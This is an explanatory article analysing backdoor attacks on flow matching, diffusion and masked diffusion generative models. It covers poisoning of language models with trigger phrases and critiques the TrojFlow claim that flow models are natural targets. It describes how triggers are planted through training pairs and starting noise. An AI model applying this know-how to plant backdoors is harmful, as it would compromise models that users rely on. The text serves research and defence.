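# Backdoor attacks on flow-based and other non-autoregressive generative models

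## How these models generate, and what a backdoor changes

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The output, or class of outputs, that the trigger produces is called the target. The model works as its users expect on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in networks that label images, and have since built them into generative models, which produce new images, text or robot movements.

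Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Non-autoregressive generators start with a full image of random noise, or a whole passage of blanks, and refine all of it over several steps. Diffusion models, flow matching models and masked diffusion language models work this way. Qi and Xu (2024) argue in *TrojFlow* that flow matching models are natural targets for backdoors, because a model that can learn to map any distribution to any other can learn a second mapping alongside the first. However, in experiments like theirs the attacker runs the training, and that control may explain the results better than the type of model does. Comparing the two explanations requires some knowledge of what each kind of model minimises in training and which inputs could carry a trigger when it generates.

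### The stamped image

The simplest case is a network that reads handwritten digits. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the training images, brightened a pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where genuine images are always dark, and gave the copies a false label. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. Its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images. When the bright pixel was present, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one.

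The same method worked on road signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the network labelled more than 90% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor could be built from three networks: one to classify the digit, one to detect the stamp, and a third to override the first whenever the stamp is detected. An attacker who has to deliver a network of fixed design cannot add the extra parts, but training can find weights that do the same work within that design. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the stamp in the digit network. The sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker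 was in the picture. Both networks had learned the trigger as one more regularity in the training data. Since a user's validation images contain no trigger, good accuracy on them is no evidence that the network is clean.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. For backdoors, the most important distinction is between data-only poisoning and training-control attacks. In data-only poisoning, the attacker can only add or alter training examples, while someone else chooses the model, the loss and the training settings. In a training-control attack, the attacker runs or alters the training, including the loss or the noise, and typically hands over a finished model.

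*BadNets* poisons the training data, but its threat model is an untrusted contractor who does the training. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who controlled only the data could not have done. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave a cleaner demonstration of a data-only attack a few months later, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They attacked face recognition systems, assuming that the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%. Five samples were enough when the trigger was a single input image rather than a pattern that anyone could wear.

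An attacker can also backdoor an autoregressive language model by poisoning only its training data, without changing the training code, and this takes fewer poisoned documents than people who thought in percentages had expected. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. One hundred documents failed, but 250 reliably made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Gibberish is a crude target, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

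*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies backdoor poisoning as the only attack on predictive models that needs control of both the training data and the data at test time, because someone has to present the trigger after the backdoor is planted. The taxonomy also lists control of source code as another means of attack, with the random number generator as an example. This example matters more for models that generate from random noise than for classifiers, because some triggers can be used only by someone who can set the noise.

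### Predicting a label, predicting the next token

A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible label. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example with the correct label y is

L = −log p_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for the network's weights. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 pays a loss of about 0.11; at 0.1 it pays about 2.30. The loss contains no notion of truth beyond the label in the data set, so a stamped seven with the label "one" pulls on the weights exactly as an honest example does. At use the network runs once and the most probable label wins.

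An autoregressive language model applies the same loss at every position of a text, with the vocabulary as the set of labels and the preceding tokens as the input:

L = −Σ_i log p_θ(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))

An autoregressive language model generates text by computing probabilities for the next token, sampling one, appending it to the text and repeating. Its only input is the text so far, so a trigger has to appear there, usually in the prompt. The backdoor shifts the next-token probabilities once the trigger is present.

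### Removing noise in steps

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. Training takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, that is, with independent random numbers from a bell curve:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for instance, the mixture contains the image at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. The network sees the mixture and the step number t, and has to say what the noise was. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) simplified the loss for this task to a plain squared error, which Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, write as

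L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

with E for the average over images, noise and steps. The simplification drops a weighting factor that the full derivation would put in front, and so gives less weight to nearly clean images and more to the harder, noisier ones.

Generation runs the damage backwards. It starts from pure noise x_T and applies, at each step,

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + √β̃_t · ε

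Here α_t is the factor for one step, ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t, and β̃_t is the variance of the fresh noise. Each step estimates the noise in the image, subtracts a portion of it, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise. A typical model repeats this about 1,000 times. A later sampler, DDIM, uses the same trained network to estimate the clean image directly, then mixes the estimated noise back in at the level of an earlier step. This lets it skip steps, though doing so lowers quality somewhat. In its common form, DDIM adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the image.

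Such a model starts from random noise, an input that a language model does not have, and an attacker can use that noise to carry a trigger. This noise trigger can be a faint fixed pattern blended into x_T or a patch in one corner, for example. The backdoor trains the network to turn noise containing the pattern into the attacker's target, while ordinary noise still produces ordinary images. A condition trigger instead sits in the input that steers the generator, such as a text prompt or a camera image. Truong and colleagues describe two ways a backdoor can reach a victim. Developers train diffusion models on large collections of data from open sources, which may include poisoned examples, and they share finished models freely on public platforms, where a manipulated copy can circulate.

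### Following a velocity field

Flow matching replaces the question "what noise is in this picture?" with "which way should this point move, and how fast?" Two papers from the autumn of 2022 set out the method. The version in Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, goes by the name of rectified flow and is the simpler to state. Take a data point x_0 and a noise point x_1, and draw the straight line between them:

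x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1, with t from 0 to 1

Someone travelling along this line from the data to the noise has the constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network v_θ sees only the current position and the time, and training asks it to guess that velocity:

L = E ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

(Both founding papers run the clock the other way, with noise at time 0 and data at time 1. The backdoor literature often puts the noise at 1, and the formulas here do the same.)

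The function that the network learns is the velocity field. To generate, one draws a noise point and solves the ordinary differential equation dx/dt = v_θ(x, t) backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. The plainest solver is Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant over a short interval h:

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · v_θ(x_t, t)

Many lines between data points and noise points pass through or near any given position, and the network's input does not identify which line it came from. Training with a squared error therefore pushes the network to predict the average direction. Liu and colleagues show that the exact minimiser is the expected value of x_1 − x_0 over all the lines that pass through x at time t.

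A toy case makes this concrete. Let the data set consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common, and let the noise be a single draw from a standard bell curve. Suppose the draw is 0.8 and the solver takes four steps of h = 0.25. At t = 1 the position is pure noise and carries no information about the data point at the other end, so the expected x_0 is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. The velocity is then 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and the first Euler step gives

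x_0.75 = 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6

From there on the position does carry information, because a point at 0.6 is more likely to lie on a line from +1 than on one from −1. Working out the averages exactly gives the whole journey:

| Time t | Position | Probability that the line leads to +1 | Velocity | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 63% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
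| 0.50 | 0.49 | 88% | −0.53 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | over 99.9% | −1.53 | 1.00 |

The point drifts towards the middle, then turns and lands on +1. Its path bends even though every training line was straight, because the field averages the velocities of different lines that pass through the same point. A single-step solver would have landed on 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which is not in the data. Liu and colleagues straighten the paths by training a second flow on the start and end points of the first, so that one or a few steps are enough.

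In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) derived the same kind of loss from a more general starting point. Ideally, the network would regress on the true averaged velocity field, but nobody can compute it. They proved that regressing on the velocity for one data point at a time gives the same gradients, so training doesn't require knowing the average. Their framework also allows many paths from noise to data besides straight lines, including those that diffusion models follow.

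If flow models are easier or harder to attack than diffusion models, the freedom to choose the starting point is a better candidate for the reason than the gradual path from noise to data, which diffusion shares as a special case of flow matching. The rectified flow loss needs only pairs of end points, so x_1 does not have to be Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues used photographs of human faces at one end and cat faces at the other, and the same training produced a model that turns human faces into cat faces. An attacker who runs the training can add pairs with a trigger at one end and the target at the other, and Qi and Xu build their case on this property. However, a velocity field has a single value at each place and time, so two paths can never cross. Unless the network receives another input that distinguishes the two tasks, triggered and ordinary starting points have to be far enough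 apart for the field to send them different ways.

### Older relatives of flow matching

"Flow" also refers to an earlier family of models, normalizing flows, which turn noise into data through a finite sequence of invertible steps. Training one by maximum likelihood requires computing, for each step, the determinant of a matrix of derivatives that describes how the step stretches space, and this restricts which networks can be used. Continuous normalizing flows, introduced in 2018, replaced the steps with a differential equation, and *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) credits them with avoiding the determinant. But training them required solving the equation again for each candidate velocity field, which *Wavefunction Flows* (2025) calls impractically slow. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) attributes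 part of the computational burden to backpropagating through the solver's whole numerical path. Flow matching still generates data by solving a differential equation, but it trains with a least-squares fit that doesn't require solving the equation.

The literature also covers two other families of models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns noise into an image in one pass, against a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. A consistency model learns to map any point on a path between noise and data directly to the data end of that path, so it can also generate in one pass.

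### Where flow matching is in use

By the end of 2024, flow matching had spread well beyond its first image benchmarks. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists large-scale work on images, video, speech, other audio, proteins and robotics. Qi and Xu note that the text-to-image system Stable Diffusion 3 relies on flow matching.

The method has since become common in robotics. In *Flowing With Purpose*, Machado, Chapin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a new standard for behaviour cloning, the practice of training a robot to imitate human demonstrations. The network outputs a short sequence of future arm movements. It starts from noise of the same shape and turns it into a usable plan in a few Euler steps, conditioned on camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions. Any of these inputs could contain a condition trigger, and the camera image is the one an outsider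 can change by putting an object on a table.

The same paper is relevant to backdoors, although its purpose was benign and unrelated to them. Machado and colleagues thought it wasteful to start every movement from one Gaussian, so they trained a library of starting distributions, one for each rough type of motion, and used the camera image and other inputs to select among them. On four tasks with a real arm, with 15 trials per task, the average success rate was 86.7%, against 63.3% for the same network with a single fixed Gaussian and 71.7% for π0, a much larger pre-trained flow matching policy. Sixty trials per system is a small sample, but the results do show one velocity field serving many starting distributions at once with no loss of performance.

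### Filling in blanks

Text does not come in continuous quantities, so one cannot add a little Gaussian noise to a word. Masked diffusion language models use blanks instead. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the standard account. As time t runs from 0 to 1, each token of a text independently either survives, with probability α_t, or turns into a special mask token and stays that way. At t = 0 the text is intact and at t = 1 it is all masks. The network sees the partly masked text and predicts the original token at every masked position, with context on both sides to go on. The loss is the cross-entropy again, over the masked positions only and with a weight that depends on the time. If the share of masks grows evenly, so that α_t = 1 − t, it reads

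L = E Σ_(masked positions i) −(1/t) · log p_θ(w_i | partly masked text)

with the average taken over t as well. The factor 1/t makes up for the small number of masked positions at early times.

Generation begins with a fully masked passage. When the model moves from time t to an earlier time s, each masked position receives a token with probability (t − s)/t under the same even schedule, and otherwise stays masked. With eight masked positions and four equal steps, about two are filled in the first step (a quarter of eight), about two in the next (a third of six), and so on until none is left. Within a step, the model samples each position independently, which makes it faster than left-to-right generation. In this basic form of the model, a token doesn't change once it is filled in, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later step.

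A masked text model always starts from the same fully masked text, and randomness enters later, when the model chooses tokens. This starting text can't hide a trigger pattern the way an image generator's Gaussian noise can, because the noise is different every time. The attacker therefore has to put the trigger in the prompt or change what the model starts from.

According to Cao and colleagues, large models of this kind, such as LLaDA and Dream, approach the quality of autoregressive models. Models of this kind also overlap with flow matching. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* describes a discrete form of flow matching, for data such as text, in which a process of random jumps between tokens replaces the velocity field.

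### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the attacker's target. For a classifier, Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that the model assigns the target label to an input with the trigger. A generator's output has no such label, so researchers judge success in different ways, and percentages from different papers do not always measure the same thing. When the target is a class of images, Qi and Xu use a separate classifier to judge the outputs. Their classifier recognised 99.10% of genuine test pictures of horses, so even a perfect attack with that target would probably not score 100%. When the target is one particular image, they report the mean squared error between that image and the model's output instead of a success rate. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a language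 model is choosing among at each position, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

A success rate also means little without a measure of normal behaviour, since a model that produced the target on every input would score 100% and fool nobody. For images the usual companion is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. To compute it, one passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through a standard image network, Inception, and records the internal features. One then summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance Σ and takes the distance between the summaries:

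FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r stands for real, g for generated and Tr for the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better. For a sense of scale, Liu and colleagues claimed the state of the art among one-step diffusion and flow models in 2022 with an FID of 4.85 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In a backdoor experiment the researchers compute FID on images from untriggered noise, before and after the attack. A small change means that the attack has left normal generation nearly intact. It is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because none of the images in the comparison came from a trigger.

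Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains something similar but not identical to the trigger. A backdoor that scores badly will activate by accident, and an ordinary user could then discover it. Work on image generators could use this measure more often.

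## The case that flow models are natural targets

Qi and Xu treat planting a noise trigger as a transfer between two distributions, like turning human faces into cat faces. One distribution is starting noise that contains the trigger, and the other is the target. A rectified flow can learn this transfer from added training pairs, so the attacker does not need to change the loss or the sampler.

For every clean pair, Qi and Xu draw one triggered pair and add the usual squared errors for the two. Clean and triggered generation both use the usual Euler solver and differ only in the starting noise. Diffusion models take more work to attack because their mathematics describes images decaying into one particular Gaussian, which has no special role in flow matching. In *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li (2023) had to derive a new noising process and a matching sampler before they could attack a diffusion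 model.

A theorem by Liu and colleagues gives the claim some support. If training reaches the exact minimum of the loss and the resulting differential equation has a unique solution, then at every time t the points moving along the flow have the same distribution as the points on the training lines. So if a fraction ρ of the training pairs are triggered, the flow carries a mixture of ordinary and triggered noise to a mixture of ordinary images and targets in the same proportions.

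The theorem does not determine which starting points end at the target. If triggered noise were indistinguishable from ordinary noise, the theorem would still hold, but the trigger would not make the target more likely, so the attacker would have no backdoor. The case that flow models are natural targets for backdoor attacks therefore depends on whether a single velocity field can separate the two kinds of noise.

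### Two mappings in one velocity field

Write u = x_1 − x_0 for the velocity along a training line, and m for the average of u over all the lines through a position x at time t. If the network outputs v there, its expected loss splits into two parts:

E[‖v − u‖² | x_t = x] = ‖v − m‖² + E[‖u − m‖² | x_t = x]

The cross term disappears because u − m averages to zero. The second part does not depend on v, so the loss is smallest when v = m, the conditional mean of x_1 − x_0.

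With mixed training pairs, that mean divides according to the kind of pair. Let p_t(x) be the probability density of clean pairs at position x and time t, and q_t(x) the density of triggered pairs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at x came from a triggered pair is

w(x, t) = ρ · q_t(x) / [(1 − ρ) · p_t(x) + ρ · q_t(x)]

and the ideal velocity field is

v*(x, t) = (1 − w) · v_clean(x, t) + w · v_trig(x, t)

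Here v_clean is the field that clean pairs alone would produce, and v_trig is the field from triggered pairs alone. The model moves points as a clean model would where w is close to 0, and as a model built only for the backdoor would where w is close to 1. The two mappings interfere only at values of w in between, where the field averages two directions and may not match either mapping.

Qi and Xu argue from the general ability of flows to connect distributions and do not work out w. The noise end of the path, t = 1, is the easiest place to do it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose that the trigger adds 0.1 to each of them. Since each number in the noise has a standard deviation of 1, nobody could detect the shift by looking at one number. Taken together, the shifts form a vector r of length

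‖r‖ = 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54

The evidence in a starting point x that it carries the trigger is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. For two Gaussians with the same spread it is

log [q_1(x) / p_1(x)] = r · x − ‖r‖² / 2

A triggered start has the form x = r + ε, where ε is ordinary noise. Substituting this into the log ratio gives ‖r‖²/2 + r · ε, which has a mean of 30.72 / 2 ≈ 15.4. Each coordinate contributes only 0.005 on average, but there are 3,072 of them. A log ratio of 15.4 means the point is about 4.7 million times as probable under the trigger as under ordinary noise. If only 0.1% of the training pairs are triggered, the prior odds of a trigger are 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by 4.7 million gives about 4,700 to 1 for the trigger, or w ≈ 0.9998.

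Those are the odds for a typical draw, but individual draws vary considerably because the term r · ε has a standard deviation of 5.54. For about 6% of triggered starts, ordinary noise would be the more probable explanation, while about 3 in 100,000 ordinary starts would be mistaken for triggered ones. The mean log ratio grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift would reduce it to 3.8, and the odds would then be about 21 to 1 against the trigger.

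The first step of generation shows what w does. As in the toy case with two numbers, at t = 1 v_clean is x minus the average training image, and v_trig is x minus the average target. With w at 0.9998, the first Euler step moves the point towards the average target, which is a blur of all the horse pictures if the target is the class of horses. An ordinary starting point moves towards a blur of the whole data set.

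The separation does not fade as the point moves toward the data. For any given image at the data end, the trigger and the random noise both shrink in proportion to t, so the log ratio keeps its mean of 15.4. The images also become easier to tell apart. However, partway along the path a slightly brighter image can resemble a uniform shift in the noise, so a full calculation needs more than the odds at t = 1.

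Qi and Xu tested their attack under conditions much more favorable to it than those in this example. They drew as many triggered pairs as clean ones, which raises the odds for the same shift to 4.7 million to 1. Their blended trigger also shifted the noise by up to four times as much per coordinate and reduced its random part.

### From the ideal field to a trained network

The odds of 4,700 to 1 describe the exact minimiser of the loss, which a finite network need not reach. *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) explicitly requires, in its derivation of the conditional mean, that the network's function class have enough capacity.

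Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, measured how far real networks fall short of the ideal velocity field. For a finite training set, this field has an exact formula, a weighted average of the directions to all the training images. In high dimensions, nearly all the weight soon moves to a single image. For 256 pairs of noise samples and CIFAR-10 images, they compared the ideal velocity with the direction of the line joining each pair. The two were closely aligned before a point had moved a fifth of the way from noise to data, but aligned much later in a two-dimensional toy data set of the same size.

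In the ideal case, this favours the attacker. After the first part of a triggered point's path, the field carries it along a straight line to the single target image, and the clean training pairs no longer affect its direction.

However, a model with the ideal field would be useless to its owner, because it could only reproduce its training images. Bertrand and colleagues found that networks produce new images because they don't learn this field exactly. They trained a network of 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network came close to the ideal field with 10 images, but the error grew with more images and was concentrated about 15% of the way from noise to data and at the very end. In a second experiment, they used the ideal field for the first part of the generation process and a trained network for the rest. When they switched 40% of the way through or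 later, the result was almost the same image as the ideal field alone would have produced.

Bertrand and colleagues studied only clean models, but their results are relevant to backdoors. A trained network departs from the ideal field early in the flow, in the same stretch where a triggered point has to separate from the ordinary ones. The calculation therefore shows that the loss rewards a field that contains both mappings. Experiments are needed to determine how well a particular network learns such a field.

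The ideal velocity field and the network's differ most for Qi and Xu's other kind of trigger, a single fixed draw of Gaussian noise tied to a single picture. The ideal field would send the exact trigger to the target picture, but every neighbouring point, however close, to an ordinary image. Nobody could recognise the trigger by eye, since it is ordinary noise. Its distribution has no density because all the probability is on one point. Liu and colleagues warn that the velocity field may be undefined or discontinuous in such cases, and suggest adding a little noise to the starting point.

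A network computes a continuous function, so it can't make that jump, but it can bend the field in a small region around the trigger. A high-dimensional space has plenty of room for such a region. Two independent draws of noise for a CIFAR-10 picture lie about 78 units apart (√(2 × 3072)), so ordinary draws almost never come near the trigger. Qi and Xu observed such a region in practice, where noise close to the trigger also produced the target or a badly degraded picture. They attributed this to the tendency of neural networks to generalise.

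### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Qi and Xu first trained a clean rectified flow on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. They then continued training with triggered pairs mixed in, for 40,000 steps when the target was the horse class and 20,000 when it was one or more specific images. For the horse class they used two triggers, a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the noise and a white square in the bottom right corner of the noise.

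The blended trigger produced a horse 94.1% of the time and the square trigger did so 91.6% of the time, judged on 10,000 generated images. The FID of ordinary images rose from 4.19 before the attack to 4.66 with the blended trigger's backdoor and 4.54 with the square's. So the attack works on this model with little loss in the quality of ordinary images.

To make the model produce particular pictures, Qi and Xu fixed one, five or ten draws of noise and tied each to its own cartoon image. The FID was 4.62, 4.46 and 4.83 respectively. The model learned these links abruptly. With one trigger, the mean squared error between output and target fell from 0.20 after 10,000 steps to 0.02 after 15,000. With five or ten triggers, the drop came between 15,000 and 20,000 steps. Qi and Xu liken this to the sudden convergence seen in ControlNet, a method for adding controls to text-to-image diffusion models.

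Qi and Xu describe the resulting pictures as nearly identical to the targets, which is generous by the standard of earlier work. With one trigger the final error was 0.024, while *TrojDiff* reports errors between 0.00001 and 0.00006 for a single target picture on CIFAR-10. A different pixel scale might explain a factor of four, but the gap is at least a factor of several hundred. The attacks differ somewhat, since TrojDiff's trigger is a whole distribution of noise and its training ran for 100,000 steps. But the flow model's error was no lower after 30,000 steps than after 15,000, so it is not clear that more training would have closed the gap. Qi and Xu do not compare their errors with TrojDiff's.

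FID rose by 0.27 to 0.64 across all five of Qi and Xu's backdoored models, which they attribute to the limited capacity of a network that has to fit several distributions. But continued training can change FID without any backdoor, and they did not train a control copy on clean data for the same number of extra steps. TrojDiff included that control. Clean training alone raised the FID of its main model from 3.18 to 4.60, and the horse backdoor added at most 0.14 to that. Much of the rise occurred because the starting model was downloaded and unusually good, and the available training code could not match it. Qi and Xu trained their own starting model, so they had less reason to expect such a drift, but their results don't show how much of the increase the backdoor caused.

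Two other measures of ordinary quality, precision and recall, look worse in the backdoored models, but the values may come from a sample of only 64 images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. Precision fell from 89.06% in the clean model to between 78.13% and 82.81% in the backdoored ones. The sample size is inferred from the printed digits, because all twelve precision and recall values are multiples of 1/64, allowing for rounding. For instance, 89.06% is 57/64 and 78.13% is 50/64. Qi and Xu mention no such sample, and refer instead to 50,000 images for measuring ordinary generation. The corresponding values in TrojDiff don't show this pattern.

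If the inference is right, the largest fall in precision is seven images, and each value has a standard error of about five percentage points. Precision and recall would then be very weak evidence of how much the backdoor degrades the model. The FID does not have this problem, because an FID computed on 64 images would be far above 4.

Qi and Xu also attacked a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, at 64 × 64 pixels. They show sample images but report no measurements, citing limited computing resources. The numerical evidence for the attack therefore comes from one data set of very small images and one kind of flow model.

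### The comparison with a diffusion model

High success on a flow model shows that flow models are vulnerable, but calling them natural targets implies that they are also easier to attack than the alternatives. For that claim, Qi and Xu rely on a comparison with TrojDiff. Both attacks used the Hello Kitty trigger and the horse class, but Qi and Xu took TrojDiff's success rates from its paper and did not rerun it. The table adds a rough correction, explained below it.

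| Training steps with triggers | TrojFlow (flow) | TrojDiff (diffusion) | TrojFlow, relative to real horses | TrojDiff, relative to real horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 75.6% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 93.9% | – | 95% | – |
| 40,000 | 94.1% | – | 95% | – |
| 50,000 | 93.6% | 85.9% | 94% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 92.7% | 87.3% with DDIM, 90.1% with DDPM | 94% | 97% with DDIM, 100% with DDPM |

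The last two columns correct for differences between the classifiers. TrojDiff's classifier recognised only 90.0% of genuine horses in the test set, against 99.1% for the one that Qi and Xu used, so the raw figures understate TrojDiff's success. The correction divides each success rate by the classifier's score on real horses. This is crude, because classifiers also differ in how readily they label an unclear image a horse. After the correction, TrojFlow's lead at 50,000 steps disappears, and TrojDiff is ahead at 100,000 steps. With the white square as the trigger, TrojFlow stays slightly ahead after the correction, at 92% against 88% or 91% for TrojDiff.

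The TrojDiff row that Qi and Xu print also mixes two samplers. The figures for 20,000 and 50,000 steps come from DDIM, but the figure for 100,000 steps comes from DDPM, the original sampler, which adds fresh noise at every sampling step. The DDIM figure at 100,000 steps is 87.3%.

The correction for the classifiers can't remove the flow model's early lead. At 20,000 steps, its backdoor success rate was 75.6%, against 0% for the other model. The 0% is odd. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that ignored the trigger and drew ordinary pictures would produce a horse about one time in ten. This suggests that the other model's triggered outputs were not recognisable pictures at that stage. Whatever the cause, the flow model reached a working backdoor in fewer steps.

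Training steps are a poor unit of comparison here, however. In TrojDiff's attack on the horse class, each step made triggered pairs only from the horses in that step's batch, which on CIFAR-10 means about one image in ten. Qi and Xu's printed procedure draws a triggered pair for every clean one. If both teams used the same batch size, the flow model saw as many triggered pairs in 20,000 steps as the diffusion model would have seen in 200,000. TrojDiff's backdoor was working well by 50,000 steps, so the diffusion model may have needed fewer triggered examples to learn it. This estimate takes the printed procedure literally and assumes equal batch sizes, so it doesn't establish the reverse of what Qi and Xu claim, but it does mean that their figures can't isolate the effect of the model.

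The starting models also differed. Chen and colleagues attacked diffusion models they had downloaded, while Qi and Xu attacked their own flow model. Qi and Xu also credit part of the speed to rectified flow, which they say generally fits data more efficiently than diffusion. If so, a flow model learns a backdoor sooner because it learns everything sooner. That would still help the attacker, but the advantage would not come from the ability to join two arbitrary distributions. A fair test would change only the training objective and keep the network, trigger, classifier and share of triggered pairs fixed.

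Nobody seems to have run that test. Qi and Xu posted their preprint on 21 December 2024, and as of October 2026 it appears to have no peer-reviewed version or independent reproduction, although a search could have missed one. TrojDiff appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. *FlowHijack* (2026) reports a backdoor in flow matching models that control robots, with success rates of up to 100%. Its triggers appear in the camera image, so it adds to the evidence that flow models can carry backdoors but doesn't check the results on starting noise.

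### What the attacker saves

The claim that a backdoored flow model can use an unchanged sampler is the best-supported part of the argument, and it follows from what the network learns to predict. In TrojDiff, the network predicts only the random part of the triggered noise, so the attacker needs a modified sampler that adds the trigger at every step. In a rectified flow, the network predicts the velocity x_1 − x_0, which contains the trigger because x_1 does. The ordinary solver therefore works without modification, and a user who inspects the sampling code will find no sign of the backdoor.

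Qi and Xu overstate the difference between flow and diffusion models when they call the ability to fit any two distributions unique to flow models. Diffusion follows one of the many paths that flow matching allows, and Liu and colleagues see no reason why DDIM and related samplers must start from the usual Gaussian. By the formulas alone, a diffusion network trained to predict the entire triggered noise could also use the ordinary DDIM sampler. The attacker has less work to do when the training objective covers everything between the two end points. Flow matching has such an objective from the outset, and diffusion models can adopt one.

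The saving in mathematics also applies only once. Chen and colleagues derived their noising process in 2023 and released their code, so later attackers on diffusion models don't need to derive anything. The saving in training time is small compared with the time needed to train the model itself. Even if the flow attack needed 20,000 steps and the diffusion attack 50,000, the difference would be 3% of the million steps that Qi and Xu used to train their clean model.

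None of this yet shows that flow models are more exposed in practice. Qi and Xu report that their attack got past two detectors designed for diffusion models, which could matter to someone who downloads a suspect model. But in their threat model, as in TrojDiff's, the attacker controls the training and later sets the noise from which the victim's model starts. Someone with that much access can also backdoor a diffusion model, though it takes some algebra and perhaps some extra hours of training. Flow models would be more exposed if attackers with less access could succeed against them but not against diffusion models, and Qi and Xu did not test such attackers.

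## The case that the attacker's access matters more than the model

An attacker who uses a noise trigger needs access both during training, to tie the trigger to the target, and when the model is used, to put the trigger into the starting noise. Qi and Xu assume their attacker has both kinds of access.

The opposing view is that the attacker's access explains the attack's success better than anything particular to flow matching. Nobody seems to have made this full argument against Qi and Xu in print. Parts of it come from research on attacks against diffusion models and parts from work on language models, while the point about loss functions is textbook mathematics.

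### Why poisoned data cannot plant a noise trigger

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, presented BadDiffusion, one of the first backdoor attacks on diffusion models. They note that standard attacks on classifiers mainly change the training images and their labels, while BadDiffusion must also change the diffusion steps. For poisoned examples, they train the network to predict the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, instead of the noise alone. Adding images to a data set would not make standard training code do this. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) draws the same contrast with classifiers. *DisDet* (2024), which studies detection, assumes an attacker who can modify the diffusion process, the generation process and the training procedure.

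Flow models show why access to the training data alone is not enough. Standard training code independently draws the data point x_0 from the data set and the noise x_1 from a random number generator. An attacker who can only poison the data can change which data points appear, but not the noise paired with them. At t = 1, the ideal velocity is still the starting point x_1 minus the average training image. Poisoned images shift this average by the same amount for every starting point, whether or not the noise contains a pattern.

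Suppose the attacker adds copies of the target picture until they make up 0.1% of the training set. An ideal flow will then produce the target from 0.1% of ordinary starting points. Which points these are depends on the geometry of the whole data set, and the attacker can't make them match a pattern they choose. Users would also see the target about once in every thousand images, so it would not be well hidden.

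The literature often blurs this distinction. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes BadDiffusion as a data poisoning attack, and Chou and colleagues themselves report that a "data poison rate" of 5% is enough. But the attack also applies an altered loss to that 5% of the data. Someone who contributed 5% of the pictures in another developer's data set but could not change the loss would not be carrying out the same attack.

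### Who can set the starting noise

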